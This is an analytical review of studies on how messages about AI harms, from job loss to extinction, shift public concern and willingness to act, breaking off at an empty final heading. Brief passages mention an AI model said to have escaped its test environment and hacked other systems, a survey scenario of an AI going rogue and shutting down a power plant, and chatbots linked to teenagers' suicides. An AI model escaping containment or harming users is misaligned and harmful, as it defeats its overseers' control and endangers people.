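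High ratings can limit what a message achieves. Someone who already gives misinformation a 10 cannot go higher, and someone who gives it an 8 has probably read dozens of stories like the ones in the experiment. A message about a present harm that people have not yet considered has plenty of room to change their views. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* describes an experiment with 993 respondents who initially thought, on average, that AI was good for quantitative skills. Those told about the risk came to believe that unrestricted use would harm these skills in the long run, and their beliefs differed from the control group's by 0.43 SDs. Support for collective restrictions rose, but demand for the tools hardly changed.

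The main text of Hoes and Gilardi's article doesn't report the effect of the immediate-harm headlines, which is needed to compare the two kinds of headline in their experiments. A figure plots the average ratings in all four groups of Study 3, but every coefficient in the text concerns the existential headlines. The article therefore neither refutes nor gives numerical support to the claim, made by Trippenbach and colleagues among others, that concern about AI rises when messages focus on nearby harms.

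The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, so a participant who expected AI to destroy humanity in 2050 should have given extinction a low score, just like someone who found the idea absurd. Surprisingly, participants rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of benefits and present harms. Few people can believe that human extinction would matter no more than biased software. Perhaps they gave high scores to anything that sounded important, and a scale that stops at 10 left no room to mark extinction as worse. Some may also have found the scenario too unreal to take the words "if it were to occur" seriously.

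Respondents to the Clearer Thinking survey, which did ask directly about concern, were most concerned about misinformation, followed by scams and authoritarian control. They were clearly less concerned about superintelligence, though still more than "somewhat concerned" on average. Hoes and Gilardi found a similar order, so their choice of questions probably doesn't explain it. But this finding, too, is about what people already think.

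### What differs between the headlines

Even if the missing estimates were available, the experiments could not show whether nearness makes a warning more effective, because the headlines differ in more than timing. As with extinction and job loss, the dangers also differ in severity, likelihood and familiarity. The kind of evidence usually differs too, since a story about a biased hiring system can report something that happened to real applicants, while a story about extinction can only report people's concerns about what might happen.

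Rewriting every headline in one style does not remove any of these differences. Using five headlines per group makes the result depend less on the quirks of a single text. But if all five extinction headlines describe something both remote and severe, averaging over them does not separate the effect of remoteness from the effect of severity.

An experiment could separate the effects of severity and timing by varying them independently. One pair of headlines could describe AI displacing office workers by 2030 or by 2060, and another could describe humanity losing control of AI by the same two dates. Comparing headlines within each pair would measure the effect of timing. Comparing headlines with the same date would measure the effect of the danger, though the two dangers differ in familiarity as well as severity. Menon and Zhang's experiment covers roughly the first pair.

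The control group read nothing, so the measured effect of the extinction headlines includes any effect of simply reading five news items about AI. Comparing the control group with the group that read about AI's benefits would partly check for this. If the benefits group also gave higher ratings of catastrophe, part of the effect would come from merely thinking about powerful AI. The main text gives no estimate for that comparison.

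### Petitions and support for regulation

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes. Besides the ratings, they asked about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development, and in Study 2 they added questions about support for AI governance and policies. These petition and policy questions come closest to what campaigners want to change, but the main text doesn't report how either kind of risk headline affected the answers. The researchers dropped these questions in Study 3 to concentrate on capability, likelihood and impact.

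The lack of reported results doesn't mean the headlines had no effect, and higher ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe don't imply more signatures. Hoes and Gilardi have deposited their data and code in the Harvard Dataverse, so other researchers can estimate these effects. The Social Change Lab has since run a British trial comparing whether different AI harms lead people to act.

### Distraction outside a survey

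Hoes and Gilardi conclude that fears about alarmist coverage may be exaggerated, because people who read about extinction still take present harms seriously. This is fairly convincing as a claim about individual beliefs after one brief exposure. It is a weaker answer to people who worry about limited attention, because participants can give every risk a 10, while a legislator with one afternoon for a hearing has to choose which risks to cover.

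Ranking risks or dividing a fixed budget between them forces people to prioritize some risks over others. Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rank outcomes by impact and, in Study 2, by likelihood, but their main text doesn't report effects on these rankings. Those effects would test more directly whether headlines about extinction lead people to rank present harms lower.

Much of the distraction argument doesn't concern public opinion at all. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it from media statements by critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

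- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It allows companies to steer discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

Critics argue that headlines about extinction draw attention away from present harms. That could happen without any member of the public worrying less about bias, so the critics could be right even if the headlines distracted no one in the Zurich experiments.

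Swoboda and colleagues find the argument largely unsupported for other reasons. They think the success of ChatGPT explains the surge in generative AI investment more simply than talk of extinction does. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

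Their evidence shows that present harms received plenty of attention while the extinction debate grew, but not how much they would have received without it. A randomised experiment avoids this weakness. One author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so critics may want a more independent assessment.

The dispute has continued since the Zurich experiments. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) points out that executives called for a moratorium in 2023, and then ignored it, while politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes and the EU was negotiating its AI Act. A survey of newspaper readers can't confirm or refute this accusation, which is about lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence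 that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether it changes what institutions fund, discuss and regulate.

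## A British trial of which AI harms lead people to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial in March 2026 to test which AI harms make people willing to act. The researchers measured this willingness after 3,467 British adults had read about harms from AI. On the organisation's index, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

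### From the plan to the trial

The group's director set out the plan in late 2025 in a funding application on Manifund. Nadel (2025), in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" in which polls show majorities in favour of stronger AI regulation but few people campaign for it. He proposed split-sample experiments, in which different parts of a representative sample would read about different harms, such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. The experiments would measure what people said they intended to do and what they actually did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

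Nadel budgeted for about 1,600 participants in eight conditions, but did not say whether one would be a control group. With 200 people in each condition, the trial could usually have detected a difference as small as 0.28 standard deviations between any two. The actual sample was more than twice as large. If the researchers kept eight conditions, each had about 433 people, and the trial could usually detect a difference as small as 0.19 standard deviations.

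The researchers assigned harms at random, so the trial can show that one harm prompts more action than another. It can't show why, because the texts differ in several ways at once. Environmental harms may have an advantage unrelated to nearness, since decades of campaigns have taught Britons how to act on them. Someone who has already signed petitions about rivers and airports may need little persuading to sign one about data centres.

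### What a score of 100 means

We can't tell from the large gap between the scores of 100 and 14 how many people the texts moved. On an ordinary scale from 0 to 100, a group averages 100 only if every member gives the highest possible answer, which is not believable for a survey of thousands of people. The index must have been rescaled, with the top harm set to 100 and the others placed relative to it.

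The meaning of the other scores then depends on where zero is. If zero is the willingness of people who read nothing, the formula is:

score = 100 × (effect of this text / effect of the most effective text)

Under this formula, a score of 14 means that the extinction text raised willingness to act by about a seventh as much as the environmental text did. The same four scores are compatible with large or tiny effects, as these invented figures show:

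| Harm | Index score | Effect if the top text adds 0.30 SDs | Effect if the top text adds 0.10 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 100 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Job loss | 58 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Relationships | 38 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Extinction | 14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

With 433 people per group, a difference between two texts has to reach about 0.13 SDs to be significant. If the top text adds 0.30 SDs, the text on environmental harms does significantly better than the one on extinction, but its lead over the one on job loss falls just short of significance. If the top text adds only 0.10 SDs, none of the differences is significant, and a campaigner choosing a text by its score would be relying largely on noise.

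The index could also set zero as the lowest result on each of several questions, then average across them. Extinction would then score 14 if it came last on most questions and slightly higher on one or two, even if all the harms were nearly tied on every question.

Chance alone can produce a wide spread of scores. Suppose the trial had a control group and seven texts that each truly raised willingness by about 0.09 SDs. The average of a group of 433 people has a standard error of 0.048 SDs. The highest and lowest of seven such averages typically lie about 2.7 standard errors apart, or 0.13 SDs, so the estimated effects would run from about 0.02 to 0.15 SDs. If the highest were scaled to 100, the lowest-scoring text would get around 14, even though all seven were equally effective.

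Extinction probably did not come last purely by luck, however. If the texts were equally effective, each harm would have a one-in-seven chance of coming last, and existential risk was also the theme that performed worst in the American message test by Trippenbach and colleagues. The low rank is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap. The order of the harms in the middle is less reliable, because a small change in the answers could alter it.

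### The petition

The petition is valuable because it records something people did. More than a quarter of the 3,467 participants, at least 867 people, signed it, so many Britons will evidently sign a petition about AI if a survey presents one.

The 26% signing rate is an average over everyone in the study, so it can't show that reading about AI caused people to sign. The texts added very little if 24% of people would have signed without reading anything, but they more than doubled the rate if only 10% would have. The average also can't show that environmental harms produced more signatures than extinction did. It could come from 33% of the environmental group and 19% of the extinction group signing, with the other groups in between, or from 26% of every group.

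The petition is also a less sensitive measure than a rating scale, because each person either signs or doesn't. With 433 people per group and an overall signing rate of 26%, a difference between two groups must be about 6 percentage points to be statistically significant, and the trial would usually detect a true difference only if it were 8 points or more. If 25% signed after reading the extinction text and 28% after the environmental text, the difference would not be significant. But in a campaign that reached a million people, a true 3-point difference would mean 30,000 more signatures.

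The response to a petition also depends on what it asks for. This one called for AI regulation, which is an obvious remedy for some harms and a doubtful one for others. A worker who expects AI to take her job may prefer retraining or a stronger union. Someone frightened of extinction may find regulation far too weak and want a ban on the most powerful systems. Job loss is often the first AI harm that people mention in surveys, so its score of 58 might suggest that worry about jobs doesn't lead to action. The score could also mean that people worried about jobs don't see regulation as the right remedy.

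### Anger, timing and concern for others

Social Change Lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act if they thought the harm was happening now, and if they were concerned for others, especially those they felt responsible for.

The second factor comes closest to testing psychological distance, but the planned experiment varied the kind of harm, not the date of any one harm. Participants therefore most likely reported how near the harm felt, as they did with anger, and the researchers could only see whether this correlated with willingness to act. As in the climate surveys, the people who already care may be the ones who see the harm as close. If so, an article that gave an earlier date would not make them more willing to act.

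Comparing harms instead of people doesn't solve this problem. Even if participants were, on average, most willing to act on the harms they considered nearest, eight harms provide only eight data points, so the correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level. Even a perfect correlation could arise because the nearest harms are also the most familiar, or the easiest to blame on someone. Menon and Zhang randomised the date but didn't measure action.

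The evidence on anger is similar. Social Change Lab expected anger to matter before it ran the trial. In an essay for Waging Nonviolence (2025), it listed grievances first among five ingredients of a successful movement and called anger the most obvious one. Anger may well cause people to act, but it may also be a sign that they had already decided someone was to blame. Research on other causes gives mixed support. Neuroscience News reports that a team led by Stefan Leach of Lancaster University analysed 1.2 million posts on X with links to nearly 25,000 petitions. Posts that expressed moral outrage received more likes and reposts, but didn't necessarily lead to other forms of action. This too is a correlation, and people who read an angry post don't always become angry themselves.

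Randomised research on climate campaigns suggests that hope of success can motivate people to act. The most effective message in an experiment described by Stanford (2026) gave examples of collective efforts that had changed climate policy, showed a short video of the energy at marches and invited people to imagine making friends through activism. Danielle Goldwert of New York University, who led the study, said that people join in when they feel their action will matter and benefit them personally. This could also explain the British scores. Residents can imagine stopping a data centre, and have probably heard of people who did, but they may not know how a signature would stop a superintelligence. If so, an extinction message might gain more from a believable plan of action than from an earlier date.

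A separate experiment tested concern for others more directly. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from an unnamed person in the future, or an AI-written letter presented as coming from their own future child. Both letters increased empathic concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to an environmental charity. With about 550 parents per group, the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than 0.17 standard deviations. The result is still a good reason to doubt that making people care more about others is enough to make them act. However, the factual report may have had some effect of its own, and concern for people alive today may be a stronger motive than concern for future generations.

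The three factors don't fully explain why extinction scored so low, either. An AI system that killed everyone would kill the reader's children, so concern for others should make the extinction message powerful. Someone who expects such a system by 2030 should also see the danger as close. Perhaps most participants didn't believe in the danger strongly enough to fear for anyone in particular. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest another reason: stories that move people to act need a victim to rescue, and extinction leaves nobody to rescue.

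### Should campaigners open with extinction?

Some people in online forums on AI safety have used the trial to argue that campaigners shouldn't open with extinction. On this view, campaigners should start with specific harms that are already happening, organise the public around them, and use that public pressure to win independent testing, incident reporting and other safeguards that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Supporters can point to the UK's Online Safety Act, which grew partly out of public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful content on Instagram, and now covers far more than that kind of content. Privacy law in California expanded in a similar way after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. These precedents show that a narrow campaign can lead to broad regulation, but looking only at successful examples leads people to overestimate how often this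 happens.

One reader who considers extinction risk massively overblown replied that they would not join a movement devoted solely to extinction, partly because it might add to the AI companies' marketing hype. They would join one against harms that are plainly visible now. Another participant then asked which harms the reader had in mind and what measures should follow. The question shows a weakness in the strategy, because a person who signs up over water use or biased hiring may want a local planning rule or an anti-discrimination law and may have no interest in testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

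In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht objects to any mass mobilisation because he expects its founders to lose control of it. If he is right, the message that wins the most signatures could still be a bad choice for people who mainly want to prevent catastrophe. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes nearly the opposite case, arguing that people focused on existential risk raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could channel the public's anxiety and anger into politics.

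The forum argument also compares protests, but the comparison is a poor test of the two messages. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest march, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. Marching through London takes much more effort than signing a petition. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group also organised the march with others including Pull the Plug, which focuses on existing harms, and the two groups were represented in equal numbers.

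Extinction may still be a good opening message for legislators. ControlAI, another campaign group, has used it to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. A legislator who meets a campaigner in person has time to hear the argument and the power to act on it. The trial measured what ordinary adults do after reading a text, so its results can't show which message to use in those meetings.

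### Children, news and an American follow-up

One suggestion is that the message about relationship harms, which scored low, would do much better if it were about children who confide in AI companions. That is plausible, since action is linked to concern for people one feels responsible for, but it is still a prediction. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same story about a harmful attachment to a chatbot, with a 14-year-old in one version and a 40-year-old in the other.

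The scores may also become outdated quickly. People had used Grok, the chatbot on X, to make fake intimate images, and in the week when that scandal peaked, participants expressed much more anger about child safety in their written answers. News like this reaches every group in a randomised trial, so it doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it could change how the harms rank because a story about children strengthens some messages more than others.

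Nadel originally wanted to run the experiment in both Britain and the United States. The Manifund application included a cheaper version with about 1,500 people in only one of the two countries. In early December 2025, with 15 days left, the application had raised none of its $25,000 minimum. The eventual trial ran only in Britain, and by mid-2026 there was no representative American experiment on which AI harms lead people to act.

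## Campaign rankings of concrete and catastrophic messages

In October 2025, five months before the British trial, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 short messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs ranked highest and messages about existential risk ranked lowest. Two other American organisations, one seeking votes for Democrats and one addressing mainly Republicans, published message tests in early 2026, but neither included a message about extinction.

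### How MaxDiff turns picks into scores

The 18 messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each theme had three messages, and Trippenbach and colleagues kept all of them to roughly the same length. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling.

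If a participant sees messages A, B, C and D and picks A as the most compelling and D as the least, she prefers A to the other three and prefers B and C to D. One question therefore shows her preference in five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C. Over 15 questions, a participant sees each message about three times and each theme about ten times.

The simplest way to score the picks appears in *What Do Dads Want in a Parenting Program?*, a study of fathers' preferences:

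score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a message about jobs appears 200 times, and people pick it as best 80 times and as worst 30 times. Its score is (80 − 30) / 200 = 0.25. If a message about extinction also appears 200 times, and people pick it as best 24 times and as worst 84 times, its score is −0.30.

Each question produces exactly one "best" and one "worst", so the scores of all 18 messages average zero if each appears equally often. A score of zero is therefore average for this set and doesn't show whether a message works. Some messages would score below zero even if all 18 persuaded every reader to sign a petition.

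### Jobs first, extinction last

Trippenbach and colleagues plot the scores in charts and describe the order in words:

| Theme | Overall result | Groups that responded most strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, and the most consistent across messages | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest participants |
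| Inequality | Low | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | None (fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24) |

Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups but fourth among the youngest adults, although according to the paper's abstract it did worst across all demographics. That exception could be noise. If people aged 18 to 24 made up an eighth of the sample, there were about 130 of them, and they saw each theme about 1,300 times. A gap between two themes would then have to be at least 0.05 on the scale from −1 to 1 to be significant. Scores in the full sample are much more precise, so existential risk's last place there is unlikely to be due to chance in who took part.

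The ranking could still be an accident of which messages the researchers wrote. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," scored badly enough to pull down its whole theme. The other two averaged zero, so the theme's average was a third of this message's score. Without it, mental health would have beaten inequality as well as existential risk. Perhaps people disliked a warning that began by praising the product. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction, and a different three might have ranked a place or two higher.

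Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to what feels concrete and immediate. The top two themes fit this conclusion, but the rest of the ranking doesn't fit well. Weapons of mass destruction ranked above chatbots that harm someone's mental health, even though few Americans have any experience of such weapons and the chatbots are a present danger to people the reader may know. The researchers suspect that news about global security raised the weapons scores, in which case the ranking partly reflects what was in the news that week.

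It is also hard to tell from the jobs result whether people would act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw a political remedy, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who thinks this way may pick the jobs message as the most compelling and never contact a representative. In the British trial, too, job loss scored well below environmental harms.

### Three explanations for the failure of extinction messages

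Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages should fail. They acknowledge that they inferred all three from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. The message test ranks themes, so its results can be consistent or inconsistent with an explanation but can't isolate one from the others.

Their first reason comes from terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death protect their self-esteem and cling to their existing worldview. On this account, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book on AI risk, attracts attention and then leads readers to dismiss it. But the themes that beat extinction also involved death. Focus groups discussing children repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who had died by suicide after talking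 to chatbots, and weapons of mass destruction could kill the reader too. Researchers could test the theory by giving two groups the same warning about losing control of AI and mentioning death in only one version.

There is also a little evidence that people don't generally recoil from this slogan. At a Harvard event about the book in March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. The respondents had chosen to attend, and the study had no control group, so the wider public may well react differently.

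The second reason is that people understand exponential growth poorly, even highly educated people who know about the bias. The message test can't assess this explanation because it didn't measure how well anyone understood growth. If it is right, people who estimate compound growth accurately should rank extinction messages higher than other people do.

The third reason is lack of personal reference. The ranking appears to support it best, since most adults have had a job and know a child, but some differences between groups don't fit it well. People aged 65 and over, most of whom have retired, responded most strongly to messages about jobs, and people without children ranked the children theme second. These participants seem to have been thinking about other people, such as grown-up children, rather than themselves.

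The researchers' own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries supports this. They identified a group called the World Guardians, who sign petitions and vote more than most. Its members are nearly twice as likely as average to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations, although they consider their own jobs fairly safe. A message can evidently seem important to people with little personally at stake.

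A simpler explanation is that most people don't believe AI will cause extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which the public considers catastrophic AI risks unlikely. Someone who doesn't believe a danger is real has no reason to sign a petition against it, however she feels about death or exponential growth.

### What last place in a ranking means

A message about extinction might still work even if participants always ranked it last. Orme (2009) pointed out in *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual Response* that participants can't say that all the items matter, or that none do. Someone who finds all four messages alarming must still name one as the least compelling, and so must someone who would ignore all four.

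*Omnivores, Flexitarians, Vegetarians, and Vegans Attach Different Importance to Eleven Motives* shows this effect in a survey of 5,111 British adults, who ranked their reasons for choosing what to eat. Healthiness, freshness and affordability came near the top, which pushed down concerns such as animal welfare. The researchers warn that a low rank means only that a motive is less important than the others on the list. Jobs and children are strong competitors and may have pushed extinction down in the same way.

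Rating scales don't force this choice. Clearer Thinking had people rate 16 worries about AI one by one, so it could average each person's answers to estimate their overall concern. A ranking of the same worries could not have shown this. Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction headlines with a control group and found that the headlines made people more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe.

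One remedy is the "dual response" in Orme's title, which adds a question after each set about whether all, some or none of the items matter. This would give the scores a meaningful zero, but participants would still be predicting their own behaviour. Comparing messages with a control group would avoid that problem but require far more people. If Trippenbach and colleagues had split their 1,063 participants between 18 messages and a control group, each group would have had about 56 people, and the minimum detectable effect would have been about 0.53 SDs. Hardly any message has an effect that large. MaxDiff needs fewer people to compare many drafts, so campaigners could use it to choose two or three to test against a control group.

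### Videos that win votes for Democrats

Unlike the MaxDiff ranking, the tests in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* measured how messages changed people's answers. The polling firm pooled survey experiments from January 2025 to March 2026 on more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style videos. They measured how much each video raised support for Democrats. On average, videos with a populist message about AI raised support more than videos on other topics. The slides plot each video as a dot but don't give effect sizes or describe the control group.

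A sample script opens with a near date and a personal threat: "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs." It then accuses big corporations of planning to fire everyone and keep the profits. It promises a guaranteed new job, income protection up to $250,000, free healthcare and secure housing, all paid for by the companies and billionaires who profit from AI.

This treatment bundles many elements, so viewers may have liked the healthcare and ignored the forecast. The outcome also differs from those in the other studies, which measure concern, policy support and willingness to act. A video can win a vote for Democrats by making their opponents look heartless, without changing anyone's view of AI. In the same slides, Blue Rose Research complains that too many conversations about AI focus on timelines and policy details, which it says miss the point for voters. Its own script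 begins with a timeline, and the experiments can't show whether that opening helps.

The firm's polling is more informative about personal stakes. In a survey of 6,594 people in March 2026, it asked about several worries:

| Worry | Concerned |
|---|---|
| Government has no plan to protect workers from AI job losses | 79% |
| Young people find fewer jobs because of AI | 79% |
| AI eliminates industries faster than new ones appear | 77% |
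| AI lowers wages "for people like you" | 72% |
| You or a family member lose a job to AI within a year | 56% |
| You or a family member lose a job within a year, for any reason | 52% |

Of the five threats that mention AI, the nearest and most personal worried the fewest people. Many respondents presumably think the event in that item, which concerns a family member's job, is unlikely within a year, so the result doesn't show that personal messages fail. In the last two rows, losing a job to AI worried more people than losing a job for any reason, though the second item should worry at least as many people because it includes the first. Naming a cause apparently made the same danger more worrying, perhaps because it gave people something specific to imagine.

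### The objection to the Blue Rose tests

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that sees productivity growth as the way to raise living standards, objected strongly to the slides. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* mainly argues that they look like a study of public opinion but serve to find the rhetoric that helps Democrats most. ITIF calls the 75% figure baseless, says mainstream economic estimates are far from it, and describes the tests as optimising disinformation.

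The criticism of the figure is fair, because the script presents it as an established projection and Blue Rose Research gives no source for it. An honest version of the script might do worse in the tests. But the experiments measured the effect of whole videos, so they don't show that the false claim was what moved voters.

ITIF is also right about some of the questions. In one, 58% of respondents preferred helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limits tech profits, while 20% preferred incentives for innovation, even if companies profit while eliminating jobs. The question didn't let respondents choose both innovation and help for workers.

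Other parts of the objection are weaker. ITIF accuses the firm of burying the finding that 44% of Americans are optimistic about AI's development and 41% pessimistic, while leading with the 69% who think that AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. But both results are on the same slide, under a heading to the effect that Americans aren't wholly against AI. ITIF also says that the poll primed respondents with talk of a rigged economy, but the phrases it quotes come from a summary written for readers of the slides, and nothing in the slides shows that respondents saw it. ITIF is also advancing its own argument that making life more affordable requires higher productivity, which necessarily eliminates some jobs, and it promotes an agenda for helping the workers who lose them.

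### Five quotations without names

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) tested messages for the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank. They surveyed almost 6,200 people, partly in a national sample and partly in six states: Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Respondents read quotations from five public figures in random order, without the speakers' names, and said whether they agreed.

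| Hidden speaker | Main point of the quotation | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI harms the working man and empowers a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | The US must cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
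| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Removing the names from the quotations was sensible, because many Democrats would reject anything attributed to Hawley. The percentages who agreed understate how differently people reacted. Only 18% disagreed with Altman's quotation, so supporters led by 20 points, but 31% disagreed with Andreessen's, where supporters led by one point.

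The quotations show what people already agree with, but they provide little evidence about concreteness. The most popular one mentions no victim, place or date. It is a call for engineers to be moral, which few people would oppose. Hawley's quotation is closer to a warning about a personal stake, but in it he also attacks the wealthy and appeals to patriotism.

Another part of the survey, which asked whether companies should face major fines or penalties in five situations, comes closer to comparing concrete with catastrophic harms. Support was 70% if an AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. It fell to 58% for a serious error in a legal case and 43% for wrong study help. Loss of control attracted about as much support for penalties as a teenager's suicide, although a power cut is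 far less severe than extinction. Deciding whether a company deserves punishment is a different task from choosing the most compelling message, so a theme that does poorly as a message may still draw support for penalties.

Toscano and Stone also ran a randomised experiment on candidates for Congress. Each respondent read about a Democrat or a Republican who took one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. Supporting liability made candidates of both parties more attractive to their own voters. But respondents had to say how a position would change their vote, and Toscano and Stone advise treating such answers sceptically.

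### Where the tests agree, and what their sponsors want

| Test | Sponsor's aim | Outcome | Extinction message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Mobilise the public for AI regulation | Ranking of messages | Yes |
| Blue Rose Research | Find messages that win support for Democrats | Support for Democrats | No |
| Toscano and Stone | Preserve states' power to regulate AI | Agreement, policy support, stated voting | No |

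All three found that people respond to the idea that AI threatens workers, and the first and third also found strong reactions to harm to children. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because a firm that helps Democrats and an institute that warns Republican politicians about their voters have different political reasons to skew their results. But all three sponsors benefit if the public appears eager for government action on AI, so their agreement on that point is less persuasive.

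People do not yet see AI as a leading issue. In the five-country survey, they ranked it below war, climate change and unemployment. Blue Rose Research places it 29th of 39 issues in the US, though no other issue gained as much importance over the previous year.

The results on economic unfairness are harder to reconcile. The populist videos and Hawley's attack on the elite did well, but inequality was one of the weaker themes in the MaxDiff test. One possible reason is that the videos combined resentment of the rich with a threat to jobs and a promise of help, whereas the MaxDiff test ranked inequality against jobs.

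Trippenbach and colleagues wrote their paper for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State. Like the campaigners on AI safety forums, they hope that anger about nearby harms will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, but they admit that it might produce only age limits on chatbots. Months before the message test, the Seismic Foundation's founder argued that people care about AI because of their children, relationships, jobs and mental health. The test confirmed part of what the sponsor expected, although mental health did poorly. The sponsor also wants to reduce extinction risk, so it had no obvious interest in making extinction messages look weak.

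Campaigners can combine themes. Engagious's dial tests in July and August 2026 favoured a story that began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with catastrophe. MaxDiff scores each message separately, so it can't show whether extinction becomes more persuasive at the end of such a story. An experiment could test this by giving one group only the part about present harms, a second group the whole story and a third group nothing.

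## Telling people that their own jobs are at risk

Messages about jobs topped the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, but they vary in how personal they are. A translator might read that AI will eliminate many jobs (a general message), that translation is among the occupations most exposed to AI (an occupational message), or that her risk of losing her own job is 45%, when she had guessed 20% (a personal message). She can accept the general message and still feel safe. Many workers in the survey by Hartley and colleagues put their own risk close to zero.

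A personal message can also reassure people. If the translator had guessed 70%, the same figure of 45% would be good news. The average effect in an experiment may therefore be zero even if most people who saw such a figure changed their minds, because they moved in opposite directions.

### From no effect to a considerable one

Baobao Zhang reported three experiments on workplace automation in 2019. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), telling people about potential job losses from automation did not change their views on immigration or trade, which are often blamed for lost jobs, in any of the three. The Berkman Klein Center adds that the information did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for future disruption. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, note that Zhang used both general and job-specific information.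 Both kinds changed people's factual beliefs about automation but not their policy preferences.

Four years later, *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023), published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), reported an experiment with a more positive result. Golin and Rauh surveyed 4,284 American workers and jobseekers aged 24 to 54. Participants first estimated their chance of losing a job to automation, robots and AI within ten years. The average answer was 35%. Half of the participants then saw their estimate beside the average for their occupation, which was in red if it was higher and in green if it was lower. The other half saw no figure. Everyone then answered questions about taxes, benefits, career plans and politics.

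The design combines an occupational message with a personal one, because the figure describes the occupation but the comparison is with the participant's own guess. About 55% saw a figure higher than their estimate. The table shows how people's answers differed from those of the control group, depending on how far the figure was from what they had guessed:

| Outcome | 50 or more points lower | Less than 50 points lower | Less than 50 points higher | 50 or more points higher |
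|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution (taxes, unemployment benefits, basic income) | No clear effect | No clear effect | +0.12 SDs | +0.34 SDs |
| Funding for retraining and income support | −0.25 SDs | Negligible | Negligible | +0.29 SDs |
| Intention to join a union | No clear effect | No clear effect | +2.8 percentage points | +9.3 percentage points |
| Intention to retrain or change occupation | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

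Bad news about their jobs made people want more redistribution, but good news did not make them want less. The two had roughly opposite effects only on views about retraining and income support. People who saw a figure at least 50 points above their own estimate wanted an average income tax rate 4 percentage points higher than the control group.

The same people also wanted a basic income 77 log points higher. Golin and Rauh took the logarithm of the amount plus one, and on that scale a move from nothing to $1,000 counts for about 690 log points. The result could mean that everyone doubled the amount they asked for, or equally that 11% of people switched from wanting no basic income to wanting $1,000 a month while nobody else changed their answer.

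### How much does a personal figure change?

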